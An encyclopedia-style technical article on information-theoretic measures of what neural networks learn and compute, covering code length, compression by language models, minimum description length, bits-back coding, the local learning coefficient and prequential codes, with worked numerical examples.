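# Information-theoretic measures of computation in neural networks

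## The question and the information theory it needs

Information-theoretic measures of computation describe, in bits, what a neural network has learned and how much processing it does on a given input. They draw on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, the theory of shortest programs that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, and the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced into statistics in 1978. Researchers have used them to compare training datasets, study why large networks predict new data well, and detect when a language model is doing more than reproducing memorized text.

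A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Most of the networks in this literature are language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It has a stack of layers between its input and output. Each layer produces a list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The next-token loss is a penalty that is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Training a language model lowers the average loss over a large amount of text.

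A network's loss does not show how much it computes, as Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) explain in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*. The loss can be low because the text is so predictable that there is nothing to work out, or high because the text is noise, which no amount of computation could predict. They trained a small transformer (the design behind most current language models) on several kinds of sequence. Its loss was lowest on sequences it had memorised, highest on random ones, and intermediate on sequences whose hidden grammar it had to infer on the spot. An intermediate loss is not a reliable sign of computation either, since a mixture of easy and random stretches would also produce one. In Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, they found no consistent pattern in the loss that would separate memorised text and shuffled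 words from unfamiliar fiction and program code. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiple Token Divergence* that any particular reduction in loss can in principle be arbitrarily hard to achieve, so the size of a reduction does not show how much computation it took.

### Code length, entropy and their relatives

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a probability model and on a binary code in which no code word is the beginning of another. An outcome with probability p under the model then has a code length, or surprisal, of −log₂ p bits, rounded up if each outcome must be encoded separately. For example, an outcome with probability 1/8 has a code length of 3 bits.

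The Kraft inequality links probability to code length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take it as the foundation of Shannon's theory and much of Kolmogorov's. It states that code words of lengths l₁, l₂, … exist if and only if the sum of the terms 2^(−l) is at most 1. This limits how many code words can be short, since a single one-bit word adds 1/2 to the sum. Probabilities determine code lengths, and code lengths also determine probabilities when the sum is exactly 1.

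Next-token loss is exactly such a code length, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 16 bits per token. An average loss of 1 bit per token can come from a text in which every token is one of two equally likely candidates, or from one in which every sixteenth token is uniformly random over the vocabulary and the rest are certain.

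Entropy is the average code length of a random quantity under its true distribution. Four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be assigned the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, which have an average length of 1.75 bits. No prefix code has an average length below the entropy, and the best one is always within one bit of it.

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution using a code designed for another. A code that treats those four outcomes as equally likely uses 2 bits for each, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. Encoding a coin that always lands heads with a code for a fair coin takes 1 extra bit per flip, while the divergence is infinite if the coin is fair and the model gives tails zero probability.

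Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity shortens the description of another. Describing the suit of a playing card takes 2 bits, but only 1 if the colour is already known, so colour and suit share 1 bit. The measure is symmetric, since describing the colour takes 1 bit, and none if the suit is already known.

All of these quantities require a probability distribution, which limits their use for describing a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however intricate the messages are. Kolmogorov complexity does not need a distribution. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. For a million zeros, it is at most about 29 bits plus a fixed overhead, because the program only has to contain the number and the instruction to print. A million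 coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits. The choice of programming language changes the value by at most a constant, roughly the length of a compiler from one language to the other.

However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program that outputs the data proves an upper limit, but there is no general way to show that no shorter one exists. For data from a computable distribution, the two theories agree on average, up to a term for the complexity of the distribution.

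### Prediction as compression

A network that predicts text can also compress it, using arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, then divides that part in the same way for the next symbol, and continues to the end of the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string AIXI. The model in the example assigns A a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. Given A, it assigns I a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After the last two letters, the coder picks a binary fraction inside the remaining interval and sends its digits, 0101010. The receiver uses the same model to rebuild the subdivisions and recovers each symbol by finding which subdivision contains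 the number.

The width of the final interval is the product of all the conditional probabilities, which is the model's probability for the whole string. Singling out an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits, so the compressed length is the sum of the losses at the separate positions. The overhead is at most 2 bits for the whole text, as Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, show. A text of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits compresses to at most 3,002 bits. For data from a distribution D and a model M, the average length obeys

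average length ≤ H(D) + KL(D‖M) + 2,

where H is the entropy. The first two terms together are the expected loss. Training can reduce only the second, because the first belongs to the data.

*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that one can therefore calculate compressed size from the loss without running a coder. The equivalence also extends beyond text. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model trained mainly on text, to compress fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format made for images, reached 58.5% on the photographs, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3% on the speech. The Chinchilla figures leave out the size of the model.

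Turning a compressor into a predictor works under narrower conditions. In principle any compressor defines probabilities, since a string with a code word of l bits can receive probability 2^(−l). Mazor and colleagues prove that this yields an efficient next-token predictor, with no increase in loss, when the compressor preserves alphabetical order. The code words for texts with the same beginning then form a continuous range. A binary search can find the ends of that range, and its width gives the probability of that beginning. Without the ordering, the result fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, whose existence is a conjecture that modern cryptography relies on). Some sources then have a fast compressor that reaches the entropy exactly, while the excess loss of every fast predictor grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.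 So some data can have a short description that is quick to produce and decode but that no feasible next-token predictor can exploit.

### The cost of the model

A compressed file is useless to a receiver who lacks the model. Strictly, then, the bits that encode the model's weights belong in the total, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. The minimum description length principle makes this total the criterion for choosing between models. In the words of Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the best explanation of a set of data "is provided by the shortest description of that data". In its oldest form the principle reads

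L(x) = min over H of ( L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ),

where x is the data, H a candidate model, L(H) the number of bits needed to state the model, and the last term the code length of the data with the model's help.

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Encoding the tosses takes 1,000 bits with a fair-coin model, but only 469 bits with a model that gives heads a 90% chance. Stating the percentage takes about another 5 bits, up to a constant (half the logarithm of the number of tosses), so the second model gives a much shorter total. With 6 heads in 10 tosses, the fitted percentage saves only 0.3 bits on the data and takes more than that to state, so the fair coin is the better explanation. For a neural network, L(H) is the difficult term. One can write out the weights, which gives a two-part code, or encode the data while the network learns from it, which gives a prequential code.

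### What the bits describe

Two measures in bits may describe different objects, so they need not conflict. The data exist before any network does, and their description length depends on what the describer can compute. The weights result from training and stay the same whatever text the model processes afterwards. A hidden state exists only while the model processes one text, at one layer and one position, and it can carry information about everything up to that point. The output is a probability distribution over the next token, and one can measure how uncertain it is or how far it is from another prediction.

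Storage size is a poor measure of any of them. The small transformer of Herrmann and colleagues has hidden states of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 12,288 bits per position, while a new token from a vocabulary of 65,536 adds at most 16 bits. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that capacity the network uses and how much of the content is new at each step.

### Six test cases

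A measure of computation should at least give sensible answers on inputs where people are fairly sure of the right one. Six such inputs recur below, most of them from experiments by Herrmann and colleagues. The expected answers are only intuitions, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that "interestingness" and task complexity are both inherently hard to define.

The simplest input is one token repeated many times. The loss may be high on the first occurrence but should be close to zero after a few more. The model has very little to compute or learn.

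Random tokens, unlike a repeated token, have high loss. If each is drawn independently and uniformly from 65,536 possibilities, no predictor can average less than 16 bits per token. Intuitively, though, they should require as little computation as the repeated token, since nothing the network could do would help. For pretrained models, Herrmann and colleagues used ordinary text with its words shuffled. Shuffled text is slightly more predictable than uniformly random tokens because common words remain common.

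For memorised text they chose software licences (the MIT, Apache 2.0 and GNU General Public licences), which appear so often in training data that a large model can reproduce them word for word. A licence is long and structured, so describing it to someone who has never seen it takes a lot of information, but the trained model already has its content in the weights. Intuitively, the loss should be low, the model should do little fresh computation, and a measure of the weights should show that the model stores something.

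A random block that appears twice is harder to judge. A block of 100 random tokens takes about 1,600 bits to encode the first time and almost none the second, provided the network keeps the block available in its hidden states and finds the current position in it. Copying the block takes some work, in memory and retrieval, but there is no rule to discover. Herrmann and colleagues call it debatable whether copying should count as interesting at all. Most people would want it to score well below inference.

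A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence by a fixed rule. Whether a model can use computation to predict the sequence depends on the strength of the generator. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learn to continue such sequences for constants absent from their training, with a fixed modulus as large as 2³². *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) reports similar success with permuted congruential generators, which scramble the result with shifts, rotations and truncation. The transformers could predict these sequences even from a single output bit per step, and the number of terms they had to see grew only as the square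 root of m.

By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a cryptographic generator's output from random bits, or guess the next bit, with more than a negligible advantage. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such generators exist if one-way functions do. The numerical library Jax, for instance, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. The test case is a generator of this strong kind. Its output should look like random tokens to any feasible network, with a high loss and nothing to learn, although a short program and a seed determine every bit.

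Intuitively, the last case should require the most computation. A probabilistic finite automaton is a small machine whose states are connected by arrows, each labeled with a token. It starts in a random state, then repeatedly follows a random outgoing arrow and emits that arrow's token. Herrmann and colleagues drew a new automaton for every input, with 3 to 12 states and 1 to 4 arrows per state, and showed the model 10 to 20 samples of 10 to 50 tokens each. To predict well, the model has to work out the automaton from the samples alone, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

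Unlike the other cases, this one comes with a number for the structure that the model must find. An automaton with n states and m arrows that uses v tokens out of a vocabulary of V takes

C = log₂ (V choose v) + m (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

bits to write down: first the choice of tokens, then the origin, target and token of each arrow. With 8 states, 16 arrows and 8 tokens out of 16 this comes to about 158 bits. A model that has memorised ten automata and only needs to recognise which of them it faces has to find log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If every state of the larger machine has two outgoing arrows with different tokens, then even a predictor that has found the machine and its current state still pays 1 bit per token, so the loss never falls to zero. A good measure should give this case a high score, and a higher one as C grows.

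## The description length of a network's weights

A two-part code for a neural network encodes the weights, then the data, using as many bits for the data as the network's total loss. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for training networks to minimise the combined length of the two parts, because counting the model's own length discourages it from memorising accidental patterns.

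A network that memorised a million random tokens of 16 bits each would have a loss near zero, but its weights would have to contain the same 16 million bits, so the total description length would not fall. Memorising a software licence can reduce the total. If each copy takes 3,000 bits to encode without memorisation and the training data contain 500 copies, storing the text once saves nearly 1.5 million bits. When every input comes from a fresh automaton, the weights can hold a general method for inferring automata, but not the 158 bits that specify a particular one. The description length of the weights therefore reflects what the network has stored, not how much it computes on a given input.

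The simplest way to describe a network's weights is to write each one as a 32-bit number. For a billion weights, this takes 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. The length is the same before training, when the weights are random and the network has learned nothing. A short program and the seed of a random number generator would be enough to describe those untrained weights. After training, the 32-bit description still includes many digits that have no noticeable effect on the predictions.

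### Counting the model in the compressed file

Counting the size of the weights can reverse a ranking of compressors. Delétang and colleagues compressed enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, and reported each result with and without the size of the model. They counted 16 bits per weight, because rounding to that precision hardly affects performance. The models are from 2022 and 2023, but the same calculation applies to newer ones.

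| Compressor | Compressed size, model left out | Compressed size, model included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | 10.2% | 1,410.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model gives the smallest file if the receiver already has the model. If not, the sender has to transmit 140 gigabytes of weights to save less than one gigabyte of text. When the weights are included, the small transformer gives the shortest total in the table. Delétang and colleagues had trained it on the first tenth of the same file, but the comparison is still fair because anything it memorised is stored in the weights, which are part of the total.

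Which model gives the smaller total, counting both its weights and the compressed text, depends on the amount of text. If the rates in the table held for any amount of similar text, the 70-billion-weight model would give a smaller total than the small transformer beyond about 1.6 terabytes. Delétang and colleagues found the same dependence in transformers of many sizes trained on Wikipedia text. For each amount of data there was a best model size, beyond which additional weights added more to the total than they saved by improving compression.

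*L3TC* (2024) presents a compressor designed to stay competitive when its own size counts. Its version with 3.2 million weights produced files half the size of gzip's on enwik9, and the saving was still 48% with the model included. A version with 12 million weights brought no further gain. Leaving the model's size out is reasonable, and still common, when the aim is to compare how well models predict. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does so for 80 language models and finds that the compression rate falls with the number of weights along a curve that flattens as models grow. But the number of bits needed to state the weights grows in direct proportion to their number, so for any fixed amount of data the total must eventually rise.

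Storage size is only an upper limit on the description length, so the 140-gigabyte figure doesn't show that Chinchilla has learned that much information. Ordinary file compression lowers this limit only slightly. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the 16-bit weights of a transformer with 38 million weights, gzip reduced them to 92.2% of their original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%. Both programs search for repeated patterns, and the digits of the weights contain few. A larger saving requires finding out which digits matter for the network's predictions.

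### Lower precision and flat minima

*Flat Minima*, a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, based a training method on this idea. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape over that space. Training moves the weights towards a low point. A flat minimum is a large connected region where the loss is low and roughly constant. The sender can state the weights at low precision there, because any point in the region gives about the same loss.

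Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the sender accepts an increase in loss of 0.01. In a sharp minimum, the weight may have to be within 0.01 of its best value. That interval is a hundredth of the range, so specifying it takes about 6.6 bits. If the loss curves upwards a hundred times less steeply, the weight can be off by 0.1, and about 3.3 bits are enough. In general, a direction with a quarter of the curvature needs one bit fewer.

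Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added a penalty to the training objective that favours such regions, using second derivatives of the network's outputs. The penalty also removed unnecessary weights and units. They reported that the method did better on a stock-market prediction task than ordinary training and two older ways of simplifying a network, weight decay and pruning.

The amount of data also limits how precisely a weight is worth stating. With n data points, the error in an estimated weight is typically proportional to 1/√n, so digits beyond that describe noise in the sample. Stating a weight to this precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits, the same rule that gave about 5 bits for the coin tossed 1,000 times. For a million data points it gives about 10 bits per weight, well below 32.

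A weakness of flatness as a measure is that it depends on the scale of the weights. In a network whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes the curvature in each of those directions by a factor of 100. A code that assigns bits to weights one at a time therefore needs a convention about their likely size.

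### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had already proposed a different solution in 1993, in *Keeping the Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They replaced each weight with a probability distribution. Training determines the centre and width of each distribution, and a wide distribution means the weight's exact value hardly matters. The bits-back argument gives the number of bits needed to transmit such a noisy weight.

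Suppose the sender and receiver agree on 1,024 possible values for a weight, all equally likely in advance, so stating one value takes 10 bits. After training, the sender finds that any of 64 neighbouring values works about equally well. The sender also has an unrelated message to deliver, and uses the next 6 bits of it to choose one of the 64 values. The sender then transmits the chosen value in 10 bits, followed by the data encoded with the network that uses it.

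The receiver decodes the weight and then the data, and can then run the same training procedure to find the same 64 acceptable values. The position of the received value among the 64 reveals the 6 bits of the unrelated message. Since 6 of the 10 transmitted bits carried that message, the net description length of the weight is 4 bits. With a grid 1,024 times finer, the value would take 20 bits and the receiver would recover 16 bits of unrelated message. The net length would still be 4 bits, so it no longer depends on the precision of the grid.

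The same reasoning works for distributions of any shape. If P is the distribution that both parties agreed on beforehand (the prior) and Q the distribution after training, the net cost is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P). The quantity to minimise is

expected code length of the data under Q + KL(Q‖P).

If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight's description length is 2.8 bits. On a grid with steps of 2⁻²⁰, sending the weight takes 21.5 bits and returns 18.7. Widening Q to a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the description length to 0.6 bits. A weight with no effect on the predictions can keep Q equal to P, which makes its description length zero. More noise shortens the description of the weights but usually increases the loss, and training balances the two. Hinton and van Camp showed how to calculate the gradients exactly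 for a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs.

Bits-back coding recovers bits that an ordinary two-part code wastes. Grünwald and Roos point out that the probabilities implied by a two-part code add up to less than 1. This is because each dataset has many code words, one for every model that could encode it, and the sender uses only the shortest. Bits-back coding uses the choice among nearly equivalent models to carry information.

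The code length depends on the prior, and a poorly chosen prior makes every weight take many bits to encode. Giving each weight independent noise also fails to use some of the freedom that weights have jointly. If the predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, the sender could increase one and decrease the other by the same amount, however large, without changing the predictions. But independent noise on either weight changes the sum, so both still have to be precise. In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier found that codes of this type, now known as variational codes, compress less well for deep networks than prequential codes. The KL term also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds on the generalisation gap.

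### Volume and the local learning coefficient

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measure the whole region of acceptable weight settings instead of assigning bits to each weight separately. The region's volume, V(ε), is the volume of weight space near a trained network where the loss is within ε of its minimum. Specifying a region that fills 1/1,000 of the allowed space takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. The region's shape doesn't affect the code length, so the code gets the full benefit when two weights can vary together.

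As ε shrinks, the volume follows a law that Urdshals and colleagues take from singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, m is a whole number (the multiplicity) and λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The LLC measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks. Specifying the weights to tolerance ε takes λ log₂(1/ε) bits, ignoring the constant and the logarithmic factor.

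Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with networks of two weights. In the ordinary case, the loss is bowl-shaped, such as w₁² + w₂². The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is then a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1, and describing the weights to a tolerance of ε = 2⁻⁸ takes about 8 bits. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect on it. The region is then a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2, and the description takes 4 bits. Their third landscape has a more complicated shape with λ = 1/4 and needs about 2 bits. A simpler loss with the same λ is w₁⁴, which stays below 2⁻⁸ when w₁ is between −1/4 and 1/4, a quarter of the range from −1 to 1. Each time the tolerance is halved, the description grows by 1 bit if λ = 1 and by a quarter of a bit if λ = 1/4.

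Neural networks easily produce such shapes. An example is a network with two layers of one weight each, whose output is w₁w₂x. If the correct output is always zero, the network is perfect whenever either weight is zero, so the minimum is a pair of crossing lines. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

Classical description length theory excludes these cases by assuming a regular model, in which different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single best point. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), where d is the number of weights, so λ = d/2. The curvature that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used affects only the constant c. Free or nearly free directions change the exponent, which matters more as the tolerance falls.

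The best tolerance depends on the amount of data. If the stated model has an excess loss of ε bits per data point, it adds nε bits to the encoding of n points. Halving ε costs another λ bits for the weights and saves nε/2 bits on the data. This is worthwhile only while nε is greater than 2λ, so the best ε is proportional to 1/n. Substituting 1/n for ε gives the main theorem of Urdshals and colleagues. They prove that some two-part code exceeds the code length under the true distribution by

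λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. This excess is the redundancy. For a regular model it is (d/2) log n. With two weights and a million data points, the leading terms come to 20 bits for a regular model and 5 bits for one with λ = 1/4.

The formula also implies that the solution with the shortest code within one network can change as the number of data points, n, grows. A solution with loss L and LLC λ has a total code length of about nL + λ log n. Suppose a simple solution has an LLC lower by 50, while a more complicated one has a loss lower by 0.001 bits per data point. The simple solution gives the shorter code up to about a million data points, where both differences reach about 1,000 bits, and the complicated one does after that. In singular learning theory, such a switch is called a phase transition.

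The theorem assumes that data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Language violates the first assumption. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point, which fits how training programs feed in text better than how people produce it. They acknowledge that their framework does not explain abilities gained through later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

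### Estimating the coefficient

No one can measure the volume of a region in a billion dimensions directly. *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which introduced the LLC for deep networks, also introduced an estimator that works at scale, and applied it to image models, language models and deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. The estimator starts at the trained weights w* and takes small noisy steps around them. It then compares the average loss L(w) at the points visited with the loss at the start:

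estimated λ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*)).

The factor nβ sets how strongly the steps favour low loss. In an idealised landscape, the formula gives the correct value. Each direction in which the loss grows with the square of the distance contributes exactly 1/2, so a regular model has a total of d/2. A direction in which the loss grows with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a free direction contributes nothing.

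In practice the sampler also needs a penalty to keep it close to w*, and this penalty affects the result. Urdshals and colleagues set its strength to 300 and nβ to 30. On a quadratic loss, a direction with a curvature of 1 then contributes about 0.05 instead of 0.5. They ran four chains of only 100 or 200 steps each, but one estimate for a model with 6.9 billion weights still took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor.

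They acknowledge that the theorems guaranteeing correct sampling rely on conditions, such as long chains with shrinking steps, that do not all hold for neural networks. The estimates also change with β, and the one value recommended on theoretical grounds is too small for stable results in their setting. They therefore compare LLCs only between training stages of the same model, with the same settings, because they hypothesize that the distortion affects every stage alike.

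The estimates are also implausibly small. The estimator is accurate for deep linear networks, where the true value is known, but for language models with millions to billions of weights it gave values in the hundreds. With an LLC of 300 and a billion data points, the leading term λ log₂ n would be about 9,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. A language model that can reproduce software licences contains far more than that. The constant the formula omits may be large, or the estimates may be too low. Either way, the estimated LLC does not give the number of bits a language model has learned.

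### The quantisation test

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether networks with a higher estimated LLC are harder to compress. They used models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models that all learned from the same text in the same order. Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many stages of training. Urdshals and colleagues compressed the models by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels. For each number of levels, they chose the range that gave the lowest loss. They then found the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5, which they called the critical number.

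The critical number rose with the LLC over a large part of training, and straight lines fitted the relationship with an R² of about 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Urdshals and colleagues excluded some of the plotted points from the fits, along with all copies from after step 90,000, when training seemed to have become unstable. For the 14-million and 70-million-weight models, they also excluded step 90,000 itself because the quantisation method failed there.

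There is a discrepancy between the fits and the theory. A grid with q levels takes log₂ q bits per weight, and the formula that Urdshals and colleagues derive is

critical bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The formula makes the number of bits proportional to the LLC, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with the LLC. The paper's introduction accordingly describes a linear relationship with compressibility in bits. But the figure captions label the plotted quantity as the critical number of levels, and the text reports that this number increases linearly "as expected". A logarithmic axis would reconcile the two, but the captions do not mention one. If the lines were fitted to the levels themselves, they do not confirm the formula. Over a short range, a high R² could not show whether the levels or the bits grow linearly. Between 20 and 30 levels, for example, the logarithm stays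 within 0.03 bits of a straight line.

The predicted slope is a more serious problem. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an increase of 300 in the LLC of a model with a billion weights should add less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Going from 100 levels to 102, the next grid the method allows, adds about 0.03 bits per weight. Any change the experiment can detect is therefore many thousands of times larger than the formula predicts from the estimated LLCs. The formula was derived for very small tolerances, and an increase of 0.5 in the loss is large. The experiment supports an association between the estimated LLC and resistance to quantisation, but not the formula.

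Training time could explain at least part of that association. The LLC rises throughout most of training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that the critical number looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC. Other work suggests that longer training itself makes models more sensitive to rounding. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, examined more than 1,500 quantised models and found that quantisation did more damage to models trained on more tokens, and less to larger models. According to *Training dynamics impact post-training* (2025), understanding of why some models are easier to quantise than others is still limited. A stronger test would compare networks of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, but with different LLCs.

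Other ways of compressing or disturbing the Pythia models gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly withstood less compression, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the trend levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at higher LLCs, as expected. Noise of a fixed size gave less clear results, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text) at random produced curves so irregular that the researchers did not compare them with the LLC.

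## Description length read from training

A sender can convey a trained network without encoding its weights if the receiver can repeat the training. Suppose both have the same 50,000 photographs, but only the sender has the label for each one, such as "ship" or "frog". They agree in advance on the network's architecture, its initial weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns losses into changes to the weights) and the random seed for training.

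The sender encodes the first few labels with a uniform code. Both parties then train identical copies of the network on those labels. The sender encodes the next labels using the trained network's probabilities, the receiver decodes them with the same probabilities, and both train again on all the labels so far. At the end the receiver has every label and, after one last round of training, the same weights as the sender. This is the prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". Its length is

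L_preq = −log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ | xₙ),

where x is an input, y its label and pᵢ the network's prediction after training on the first i labels. Each term is an ordinary loss, taken before the network trains on that label. A researcher who only wants the code length can add up these losses without sending anything.

### A coin and a thousand labels

The same scheme works with a much simpler learner. Laplace's rule predicts coin flips by adding one to the number of heads and one to the number of tails seen so far. After h heads in i flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(i + 2). Suppose a coin lands heads seven times and then tails. The rule gives the seven heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, so encoding them takes 3 bits. It gives the tail a probability of 1/9, which adds 3.17 bits, for a total of 6.17 bits.

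In hindsight, the best fixed probability of heads is 7/8, and a code based on it encodes the same eight flips in 4.35 bits. The regret is the difference, 1.82 bits. The sender needs these extra bits because neither party knew the coin's bias at the start.

Retraining a neural network after every label usually takes too much computation, so researchers encode the labels in blocks. The following example has 1,000 labels in ten classes.

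| Labels encoded | Labels already used for training | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.8 | 480 |

The prequential code takes 1,252 bits, compared with 3,322 for a uniform code. After training on all 1,000 labels, the network's average loss on them is 0.05 bits, so a receiver who already had the trained network would need only 50 bits to decode the labels. The regret is therefore 1,252 − 50 = 1,202 bits.

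Regret corresponds to L(H), the number of bits needed to state the model in a two-part code. However, all 1,252 bits encode labels, and the receiver has to derive the weights from those labels. Regret is usually interpreted as the model's share of the code, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call a heuristic in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret bounds a description length of the weights.

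*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on new data, the test loss, instead of its loss on the training labels. If the test loss is 0.7 bits per label, encoding 1,000 new labels would take 700 bits, and the excess description length (EDL) is 1,252 − 700 = 552 bits.

Both measures are areas on a graph of the learning curve, with the number of labels seen on the horizontal axis and the bits per label on the vertical axis. The curve in this example is a staircase with steps at 3.32, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and the area under it is the prequential code length. The regret is the area between the staircase and a horizontal line at the training loss of 0.05. The EDL is the smaller area above a line at the test loss of 0.7. The strip between the two lines is 1,000 labels wide and 0.65 bits high, so

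regret = EDL + n × (test loss − training loss).

The last term, 650 bits, is n times the generalisation gap. It measures how many fewer bits it takes to encode the training labels with the final network than the same number of new ones. Regret includes any improvement in encoding the training labels, even from memorising exceptions, while EDL includes only the improvement that carries over to new data. Training until the loss on the 1,000 labels reached zero would raise the regret to 1,252 bits, the length of the whole code, but the EDL would increase only if the test loss fell.

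The two measures differ most when the labels are random. A network that memorised 1,000 random labels from ten classes would have a regret of about 3,322 bits, but its EDL would be about zero if it still gave every class equal probability on new inputs.

### Code lengths for image labels

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. A uniform code for the labels takes 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several ways of encoding these labels with a network, and includes the network's own description in every code length. The table gives code lengths in kilobits, with accuracy on test images in brackets.

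| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 (10%) | 166 (10%) |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 (98.4%) | over 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 (98.4%) | over 14,000 (93.3%) |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 (90%) | over 92.8 (70%) |
| Variational | 24.1 (95.5%) | 89.0 (61.6%) |
| Prequential | 4.10 (99.5%) | 45.3 (93.3%) |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 (99.5%) | 34.6 (93.3%) |

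The two-part figures are lower bounds because they count only the bits needed for the weights, not those needed to encode the labels using them. In the random-subspace code, training can move the weights only along a few hundred or a few thousand random directions, which a short seed specifies.

The variational code, which uses noisy weights and the bits-back argument, compressed the labels, but it was about six times as long as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. (One of the paper's tables gives 22.2 kilobits for the variational code on MNIST instead of 24.1.) The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and inaccurate. The prequential results show that the networks that predict best can compress their data, although the variational results alone could suggest otherwise.

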